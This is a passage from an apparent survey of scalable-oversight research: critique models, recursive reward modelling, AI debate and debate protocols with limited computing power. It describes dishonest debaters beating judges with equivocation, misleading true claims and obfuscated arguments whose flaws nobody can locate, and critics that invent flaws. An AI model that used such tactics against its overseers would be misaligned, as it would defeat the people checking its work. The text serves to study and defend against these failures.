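Leike and colleagues accept that their assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. If the agent only answers "yes, the program works", checking the answer takes the same work as finding it. They argue that judging becomes easier again if the agent must also explain its answer, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. Explanations help less with an answer like "there are no bugs", which may have no short proof.

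Proofs fit the assumption well. A mathematician can often find a mistake in a proof without knowing how to prove the theorem. But Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained to get the right final answers often accepted invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws. They had to train a model specifically to judge proofs before they could use it to train a model that wrote them.

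**Code** has the advantage that people can run it. One failed test proves a fault, but passing tests prove less, because they may not cover the case that fails. Judging code by reading it is less reliable. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models frequently rejected correct code, and did so more often when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix. Jin and Chen propose running both the original code and the model's fix on a set of tests, so that the verdict doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

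It is less clear whether **long reports** are easier to judge than to write. Leike and colleagues point out that an excellent research paper takes expertise and hard work to write, while peer reviewers routinely assess papers in much less time. However, a review can be quick because it is superficial. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on papers containing 145 planted errors. The models found only a small fraction of the errors with ordinary instructions, and roughly twice as many when one added sentence told them to verify the paper. Both models were more than a year old by then, so newer ones may well do better. But *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also reports relatively poor results for existing review systems on contradictions that a model had inserted into papers, even though clumsy wording may have made these easier to find than real mistakes.

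*PRISM* (2026) is more encouraging, because some of the automated reviewers it tested caught more critical flaws than human reviewers did. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a reviewer can be good at noticing weaknesses in a method and still miss a number that contradicts another one twenty pages earlier. The research agent's report needs both kinds of checking, and someone also needs to read the run log, which peer reviewers don't normally see.

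**Forecasts** are difficult to judge because the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet. Suppose the agent predicts that doubling the job-training programme would raise employment by 2% within five years. Helpers can check the data and the arithmetic, but the judge still has to decide whether the past is a good guide to the next five years, which is most of what made the forecast difficult. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that such questions can become circular. Judging a proposal to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

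**Advice with delayed effects** has the same problem, and people may be unable to undo the results of following it. Leike and colleagues include introducing a new gene into an ecosystem among the tasks that people can't judge alone and that recursive reward modelling is meant to handle. But a helper that predicts what the gene will do may have a job about as hard as the adviser's, rather than a simpler or narrower one.

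### Early experiments with model-written critiques

OpenAI tested single-step versions of this kind of help in 2022 and 2024. The models were much weaker than today's, so the success rates are out of date, but the studies introduced useful ways to measure how well a critic works.

In the 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they had eight critiques from a model than when they worked alone. Some of these extra flaws might have been false criticisms that people accepted, so the researchers asked other people to write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid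 hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it.

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities: generating an answer, detecting that an answer is flawed, and explaining the flaw. They had a model write two answers to the same question and measured the quality of:

- an average answer (generating)
- the answer that the model itself rated as less likely to be flawed (detecting)
- the answer that came out better when a person judged how serious the model's written criticisms were (explaining)

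If the answer chosen by detection is better than the one chosen by explanation, the model may be recognising flaws that it can't put into words for a judge. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries, and it didn't shrink as models got larger. They also found one on a logic puzzle in which a flaw is a condition that the answer fails to meet. But for addition and reading comprehension, the critiques were more useful than the model's own ratings.

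The gap for summaries may have a more innocent explanation. A model might detect the writing style of a person whose summaries are often poor, and rate a summary low without detecting any particular flaw. In either case, critiques alone can't convey everything that affects the model's rating. Saunders and colleagues say their approach doesn't address problems that a model can't express in words, and that these may be a core difficulty of alignment.

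In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The programmers then ranked critiques of the code. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had missed it. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, on these rankings.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. However, the models also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems the critic reported, but a critic that caught more real bugs also raised more false alarms. People working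 with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone and caught a similar number of bugs.

The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training, because they never trained a coding model on the judgements that people made with CriticGPT's help. They called critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and said they didn't know whether it could support further steps. The code was also short, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* says that supervising future agents would require methods for understanding long and complex tasks.

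### Is a critique easier to judge than the work?

A judge who can't assess a report directly may find it easier to assess a criticism of it, because the criticism directs attention to a particular point. If the criticism is also too hard to assess, the judge could look at a criticism of the criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each criticism is easier to assess than what it criticises.

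In one study, 32 graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with 64 questions per subject. Some participants answered the questions directly. Others read two of these answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group read two answers and two critiques of them, then critiqued the critiques and gave their own answer. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. Participants also grew more confident, and in most subjects they took less time.

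However, the later groups could use other people's work. A critique of critiques uses two answers, two critiques and one final judgement, which Wen, Lou and colleagues count as about the same effort as five answers. So they compared it with a majority vote among five direct answers, and with a majority vote among critiques that took the same total effort.

| Subject | Better of the two majority votes | Critique of critiques | Difference, in questions out of 64 |
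|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 60.8% | 60.9% | 0.1 |
| School mathematics | 86.6% | 90.6% | 2.6 |
| School Chinese | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0 |
| Reasoning about figures | 78.1% | 79.7% | 1.0 |
| Civil service exam | 84.9% | 85.9% | 0.7 |

Compared with these baselines, the extra layer raised the score by more than one question only in mathematics. In English and mathematics, adding a third layer of critique raised the score by about two questions over the best majority vote of equal effort. The results are consistent with the idea that critiques are easier to judge, but the extra effort could explain most of the improvement over a single answer.

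Wen, Lou and colleagues then replaced the human answers and critiques with ones from two Qwen2.5 models. Participants got 34% to 44% of the questions right alone. After reading the models' answers or critiques, they got 53% to 72% right, usually somewhat more than the models had at the previous step. But in three of the four settings, accuracy was lower at the third layer of critique than at the second, by one to three questions.

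These tests also left out every question that the model always got wrong, which is where a judge would need the most help. A further experiment with models as critics suggests what might happen on such questions. When both original answers were wrong, one small model found the right answer 13.6% of the time and another 1.1%. By the third layer, the figures were 2.7% and 1.3%. These critics mostly chose between the answers they were given, so adding layers couldn't recover a point that all the models had missed.

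### Training critics to report real flaws

A judge who rewards a critic for reaching the right verdict may still get bad critiques. Shao and colleagues ran into this problem at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They trained a model, the verifier, to list the problems in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close its score s′ came to an expert's score s:

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

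Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because step 7 is wrong. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an imaginary error in step 3 still gets the full reward of 1, so training would never correct the verifier's mistake, and the model that writes the proofs would receive useless advice.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's critiques, and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a critique that invents an error in step 3 and gets a grade of 0 now earns no reward.

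This is close to the structure Leike and colleagues proposed. Experts train the meta-verifier, which helps to train the verifier, which trains the model that writes proofs. Each job is also narrower than the next. For example, checking whether step 3 contains a stated error takes less work than searching the whole proof for errors.

After this training, the average quality of the critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The increase is weak evidence that the critiques improved, because the verifier was trained to get high scores from the meta-verifier. The finished system's results are better evidence. Mathematical experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

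In the last two rounds of training, models also replaced the experts who had scored new proofs. The system produced many critiques of each proof and used the meta-verifier to discard unfounded ones. If no valid problem remained, the proof got full marks. Shao and colleagues say that, in spot checks, these scores agreed well with expert judgement. But the meta-verifier can only reject unfounded critiques, so if every critique misses the same flaw, a wrong proof gets full marks.

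Work from 2026 suggests that invented flaws are still common in some settings. In *PRISM*, one automated reviewer invented about 3.6% of the flaws it reported and another about 16.2%, although all the invented flaws were minor. *HalluPeer* (2026) also reports the same kinds of unsupported claims in human-written reviews for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured how invented flaws affect the final answer. A model attempted 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and the first model revised the rejected ones. The reviewer was the same model in one version and a model from a different family in another.

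| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Rejections that were justified | Acceptances that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 69% | 83% |
| Different family | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 96% | 71% |

Revision with the different-family reviewer raised accuracy from 52% to 64%. Self-review raised it to 58%, a gain that could easily be chance. Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's precision should matter more than how many errors it detects. That makes sense if another model acts on every criticism automatically. A judge who can check each criticism may prefer the reviewer that raises more false alarms, because its acceptances were more trustworthy. The comparison is also small, and some of the different-family reviewer's acceptances were failures to produce a readable review, which happened on 16% of the problems.

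A critic can be useful even if it is weaker than the model it criticises. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a small model criticise a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. This raised accuracy from 62% to 72% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52% on difficult science questions. Misleading critiques could make the results worse, so the researchers trained only on relevant critiques that led to a correct revised answer.

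To apply this filter, they had to know the correct answers. *ReCrit* (2026) also requires known answers, because it rewards a critic for correcting a wrong answer and penalises it equally for turning a right answer into a wrong one. Without known answers, developers can plant errors whose locations they know, as McAleese and colleagues did. But McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs differed considerably from the ones models make naturally. A critic trained on planted coding errors might become very good at finding a wrong variable in the research agent's code and still not notice that the report leaves out 199 of the 200 tests.

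## What does debate assume about finding the flaw in an argument?

Debate doesn't need planted errors to train a critic, because it rewards a model for beating its opponent, whichever flaw the model points out. Irving and colleagues based the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treated this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

### The rules of the game

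In the 2018 game, two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each model chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a lie.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Debater A answers Alaska and debater B answers Bali, which sounds warmer. A objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. B replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate covers this one line of argument and leaves out Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers and every other destination. A would lose if it now switched to Hawaii, because it would be admitting that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

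All the possible arguments and replies form a tree, and a debate follows one path through it. The right answer depends on the whole tree, so the path is good evidence only if both debaters choose strong moves. If B had a decisive objection to Alaska and missed it, the judge would learn nothing from B's silence. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that the verdicts mainly serve to train the models, and that a single transcript supports the winner's answer only if the loser raised the relevant criticisms.

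Training therefore has to keep both models good at finding flaws. Irving and colleagues warn that both models could become honest and lose the ability to spot lies, after which one could start lying again and win for a while.

### Why a weak judge can settle a hard question

To find out how much a judge could learn from debate in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is such a judge for which optimal play gives the right answer within a polynomial number of turns. The proof alternates between "there is" and "for all", as the analogy for recursive reward modelling does. A makes the "there is" moves, B makes the "for all" moves, and the judge checks the result.

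Their example of counting primes shows how the game works. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, but suppose A claims there are 78,499. A must also say how many there are in each half of the range, and might answer 41,538 and 36,961. The upper half actually has 36,960, so B challenges that count. A then has to split the upper half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some additions and test that number.

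At every split, however, B has to know which half contains the false count. For numbers up to a million, B can find out by counting. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 10^30 steps, although the debate would need only about 200 splits. The theorem covers such cases because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It therefore shows that a weak judge need not be what limits debate, but it doesn't establish what real models could do. Irving and colleagues don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

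Repeated splitting also assumes that a wrong conclusion contains a wrong step, which may not be true when the steps involve chance. Suppose A reports a simulation in which a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row. Each toss is plausible, but the chance of getting all heads is about one in 10^30. B can't point to a wrong toss, but could point to the total number of heads. Irving and colleagues doubt, however, that misleading simulations always have such an obvious sign.

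The paper's main experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image and named different digits, one of which was correct. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that could identify the digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the correct digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the rate rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. About half of the gain with six pixels disappeared if the lying debater didn't have to name a digit in advance.

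The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and they could try thousands of continuations before each move. The experiment therefore shows that honesty can have an advantage when good replies are easy to find.

### Human debates about physics

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tried the game with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. One question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. People who understood the physics acted as debaters, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges who didn't understand the physics to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes.

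Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. So the team kept changing the rules as the dishonest debaters found new ways to win.

| What the dishonest debater did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Both sides list their claims, and the next round covers one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that together were misleading | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
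| Changed what a word meant to suit each challenge | The opponent can question an earlier copy of the debater |
| Returned to the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the score |
| Claimed 99.99% certainty where 98% was right | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The debates about icebergs show why it helps to question a copy. A dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill over. If it means the ice and the air, the displacement stays the same. The debater could use either meaning, depending on the objection. A copy from an earlier round has to choose a meaning without knowing which one will help later. (Since nobody can copy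 a person, one version of the rules used a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds.)

In theory, letting debaters question copies of each other extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. This result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

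None of these changes stopped another dishonest strategy. Barnes found an early example while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake.

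Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know it exists. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and argues:

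1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, step 2 is false, because F is false. If A is false, step 1 is false, and logicians count step 2 as true. The honest debater knows that one step is wrong, but can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Whichever step the honest debater challenges, the dishonest one splits it again using another uncertain statement. After ten rounds of splitting, the full argument would contain 1,024 small claims, only one of them false. An honest debater who guessed at every split would have a one in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

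An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one to the judge. In each of two honest physics arguments, the debaters had made around 30 claims before they were halfway through, and a mistake in one of many claims could undermine the conclusion. The dishonest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater would say of an obfuscated argument. Obfuscated arguments win if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, but rejecting every argument that might contain a hidden flaw would also mean rejecting long honest ones.

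The earlier rule changes don't solve this problem, because they work by forcing debaters to be precise and consistent. A dishonest debater can commit to every claim in an obfuscated argument and answer every question about it consistently. Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring so that an honest debater could say "if A is true, then B is false" without knowing which of the two is false. This lets the debater state accurately what they know, but it doesn't locate the flaw.

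A reader of their post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she was concerned that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which makes it hard to justify to a judge who hasn't.

The debaters could instead write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate the judge could check every claim, but this works only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters run in polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions about problems in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers and may occasionally be wrong. Debate would then lose most of the power it has in the PSPACE theorem.

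They make an exception for arguments that fail only if many of their steps are wrong, because checking steps at random would then find a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed a protocol for arguments with similar robustness.

The evidence from the human debates is informal. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. In reply to a comment, she also said she hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. So the debates don't show how often trained models would find this strategy, or how often a better opponent would defeat it.

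### A number whose factors nobody can find

An example from arithmetic shows that the problem doesn't depend on the skill of a few debaters. A computer can quickly show that a number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of them. For example, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 83 and 97. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a fast method for factoring such numbers on an ordinary computer, and the RSA encryption system relies on this.

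Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit composite number. The honest debater runs a test and reports that the number is composite. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues:

1. It has no factor below some number X.
2. It has no factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. The dishonest debater splits whichever interval the honest one challenges and claims that neither part contains a factor. Eventually they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it divides RSA-2048. An honest debater who guessed at every split would have less than one chance in 10^300 of arriving at a factor, so the judge would almost always find that the dishonest debater's last claim was true. An honest debater who could reliably choose the right interval would be able to factor RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to do.

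Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof behind the test is much easier than factoring the number. If so, failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that the proof is correct, while failing to find a factor shows very little. The physics arguments are more worrying because they have no such obvious difference in difficulty. Mathematicians have also believed some incorrect proofs for years.

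### When a model knows more than it can show

How much obfuscation matters depends on how often justifying a model's knowledge to a person would take a very long argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) analyses the case where a model uses efficient shortcuts that people can't check directly. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000, so the full argument has a million steps. If the opponent can identify a wrong step, the debaters need to write out only 2,000 steps, the model's own 1,000 and the 1,000 that justify the disputed one. If neither debater knows which step is wrong, they may have to go through the whole million.

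Barnes and Christiano believe that human experts often have good grounds for 90% confidence in a claim but no argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. A model might likewise rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training data. Barnes told Filan that it is unclear how a judge could check such a rule without going through all the data.

The same problem arises in iterated amplification, even though it involves no dishonest debater. Irving and colleagues describe debate and amplification as approximately equivalent, since both work through a tree of sub-questions.

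Suppose the person in charge of the team asks whether RSA-2048 is prime, and splits this into 1,000 questions, each about whether the number has a factor in a particular interval. Each copy of the model searches for a while, finds nothing and answers "probably not". The person combines these answers and wrongly concludes that the number is probably prime, and the next model learns this answer. In a comment on the 2020 post, Barnes described the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a split that includes questions the model can't answer. It isn't always possible to tell such a split from a good one without unpacking the whole tree.

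### What if the judge is wrong about the last claim?

Even if the debaters can find every flaw, the judge still has to recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. The formal models assume that the judge answers the final small questions correctly.

People often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater could open with a falsehood that the judge already believed, and that no single line of argument would change the judge's mind. They suggested using several judges, selecting good judges, and training them. But extra judges don't help if most of them share the mistaken belief.

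For example, suppose most judges believe that a p-value of 0.01 means a 99% chance that an effect is real. A research agent could defend its report on the job-training programme with an argument in which this is the only false step. The critic finds and challenges this step, but the judge rules for the agent. The critic can still win by breaking the issue down into claims that the judge gets right, but only if such claims exist and the debate is long enough. A judge who is right about 99% of small claims may therefore give the wrong verdict in most debates if training teaches models to build their arguments around the other 1%.

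*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate rule for when nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ. Debater A argues for a statement and B argues against it. B can mark up to a fraction ε of the questions in μ, and if the debate reaches a marked question, B can replace the judge's answer with any other.

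If A's statement is false and relies on the judge's mistakes, B can mark the questions that the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers. B can also replace correct answers with false ones, so A needs an argument that doesn't depend on a few answers. For example, if μ consists of 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.2%, B can mark two questions, which is enough to defeat an argument that relies on one answer but not one that needs only three of its five supporting answers. With unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when it has an argument that would survive errors in any fraction ε of the questions.

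The protection depends on the choice of μ. If μ consists of the questions people normally answer, the judge may be wrong about only one in 1,000 of them, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate towards the questions the judge gets wrong. If μ consists of the questions that debates actually end with, developers can see these questions but still have to assume that the judge gets nearly all of them right.

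B's choice of questions is also far too large to write out. Irving suggests saving a copy of B at the start and asking it about each question separately, to decide whether to reject it. Testing the copy on a random sample from μ can check that it doesn't reject too many. However, the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked whether B might have too much power. His example was deciding whether a computer program ever stops, but the same difficulty could arise with the job-training report. If μ covers everything that people normally judge, the questions relevant to one training programme are a tiny fraction of it. B could mark all of them, and A would lose even if its claim were true.

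Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known correct answers. Irving replied that on some questions, a team of experts with more time could give more accurate answers, which would make it possible to estimate ε if μ is known. He also suggested raising ε until the method stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it bases ε on what keeps the method competitive rather than on what makes it safe.

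## Which arguments can debate check when the debaters have limited computing power?

The theorem that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, so a dishonest one can win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate. Since 2023, researchers have designed three protocols (sets of rules) that deal with such arguments. They have proved a theorem about each protocol, but each limits the arguments that debate can check. In all three, one debater (the author) makes and defends a claim, and the other (the critic) checks it.

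### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring the debater who makes the argument to write it out in full. In the simplest version, that debater lists every step, the other debater points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

An honest critic can find a flawed step, because each step is small enough for a person to judge and the critic can check them one by one. If the argument has a million steps, the critic may have to check them all, but the judge checks only one. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

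Obfuscation fails here because the author can't leave the flaw in an unwritten part of the argument. For example, to defend the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime, the author would have to write out a search through every possible factor, which would take more than 10^300 lines.

The author must, however, produce an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For a large software change, this would mean documentation that answered every plausible objection in advance. The protocol also can't help when a model can give the right answer but can't produce such an argument, and the 2023 paper leaves that case open.

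People don't always agree about a step, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose the author is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. The author must state how likely a person is to see the flaw, say 75%. If the critic disputes this, the question goes to many people, and the author wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

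Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes a limit, K, on their combined effect. If every probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K points. The number of human judgements grows with K². In an argument of a million steps, K could be around a million, but the protocol saves work only if K is well below 1,000, the square root of the number of steps. The constants in the published version are also large, so even with K = 1 it would need about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. Theorists rarely tune such constants, so this isn't an estimate of how many judgements a practical version would need.

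In theory, a judge can decide a debate by reading little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge must read. In its protocol, one debater writes out the judge's own reasoning as a series of simple logical operations, and the other gives the position of one that is wrong. The judge reads this position, the result recorded there and the two values it came from. If there are a million operations, the position takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits.

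This is close to the minimum. If the right answer depends on all of a million input bits, any judge must read at least about 20 bits. However, a bit is much less than a considered human judgement, and the result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it holds for weaker debaters.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

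Prover-estimator debate lets the author leave most of the argument unwritten, and it doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. The author is the "prover", and the critic is an "estimator" that only gives probabilities. A debate goes like this:

1. The author answers the question, and the critic gives the probability that the answer is yes. The author earns a small reward, which is larger on average if the critic's estimate favours the author's answer.
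2. The author states whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the answers to the sub-claims. With the aggregation rule, these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction that the author predicted, the author gains in proportion to the difference and the critic loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, the author loses.
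5. The author picks a sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At the last level, the judge's verdict takes the place of the critic's new probability.

For example, suppose the critic gives a 30% probability that the job-training programme raised earnings, then gives probabilities for the sub-claims that imply 80%. If the author called the 30% too low, the author gains in proportion to the 50-point difference. To avoid this, the critic would have to give probabilities consistent with its low estimate at every step down to a claim that the judge can check.

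Suppose the author splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. In the earlier game, the critic had to pick the false one. Here the critic can give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, and the author has to find a mistake in those estimates. The author will probably pick a true sub-claim, for which the critic's estimate is only 10 points too low. If the author obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. So if neither debater can locate the flaw, the critic wins.

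The proof extends this to every strategy the author might use. It starts with a critic that gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever an error in the critic's estimates would let the author gain on average over many questions, the proof corrects it. After a limited number of corrections, the author can't gain from any remaining errors. The resulting critic needs only somewhat more computation than the author.

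However, nobody can run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The theorem establishes that a good critic exists, but developers would have to find one by training.

### How strongly a conclusion depends on its parts

A critic that can win by spreading doubt can also use doubt against an honest author. Suppose a true claim has 99 sub-claims, all of which must hold. The critic can claim that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim would then have about a 99% chance of being true, but the whole claim would certainly be false. The author knows that the critic is badly wrong about the whole claim, but can only point to an error of about one percentage point in the probability of each sub-claim.

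Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the author to have a stable argument. A split is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε, however the errors coincide:

if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

An argument with a low ρ is robust. Suppose a drug counts as effective if a majority of 99 studies are sound and support it. If 66 studies appear to do so, the majority disappears only if at least 17 of them are wrong. In the worst case, exactly 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are always wrong. Each study is then wrong with probability 17/66, about 26%, and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4.

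If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, a single error overturns the majority. If one of those 50, chosen at random, is always wrong, each is wrong with probability 1/50 but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 50. If the conclusion requires all 99 studies to hold, ρ is 99 by the same reasoning.

Stability limits how well the critic can hide a large error among small ones. Suppose ρ is 4 and the critic's probability for a claim is 40 points too low. To stay consistent, the critic must be wrong by at least 10 points about some sub-claim. The protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ at each level, so a 10-point error about the sub-claim is worth as much to the author as a 40-point error one level up.

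An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong as a result. The old definition limited the change in each sub-claim's conditional probability, which is its probability given the answers to other sub-claims. The new one limits the change in marginal probabilities, which ignore the other answers. The two can differ widely, as in the critic's claim that exactly one of 99 sub-claims is false. The last sub-claim has a marginal probability of 1/99 of being false, but if the other 98 are true, its conditional probability of being false is 100%. Three of the paper's authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error and also helped to design the third protocol.

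### Checking sub-claims at random

Li and colleagues use the same condition in a simpler game, fractional-block-sensitivity debate. (Fractional block sensitivity is an older measure from complexity theory that turns out to be equivalent to stability.) The author and critic agree in advance on an aggregation rule and a limit on ρ. In each round:

1. The author splits the claim and gives an answer to each sub-claim. By the aggregation rule, these answers must support the author's original claim, or the author loses.
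2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the result is over the limit, the author loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, with more weight on some than on others, and the next round is about that one.

After a fixed number of rounds, the judge answers the last sub-claim. The author wins if the judge's answer matches the author's, and otherwise the critic wins.

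The critic gives each sub-claim a weight and never needs to know which one is false. It chooses the weights with the smallest total for which every set of errors that could change the conclusion weighs at least 1. That smallest total is the split's ρ. If 66 of 99 studies are in favour, the critic gives each of those 66 a weight of 1/17 and the rest a weight of 0. Any 17 of the 66 then weigh 1 in total, and all 66 weigh 66/17, or about 4.

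Now suppose the author's claim is false. The author's answers support it, so some of them must be wrong. Correcting all the wrong answers would change the conclusion, so their weights sum to at least 1. The critic picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, and the total weight is ρ, so the probability of picking one with a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ.

The author then has to defend a false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the critic has caught the author with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The chance in a single run is small, so the critic repeats the debate many times. The table shows how many runs the critic needs when each debate has three rounds, if the arguments in each round are equally sensitive.

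| What supports the claim in each round | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies, majority needed | about 4 | 1 in 64 | about 190 |
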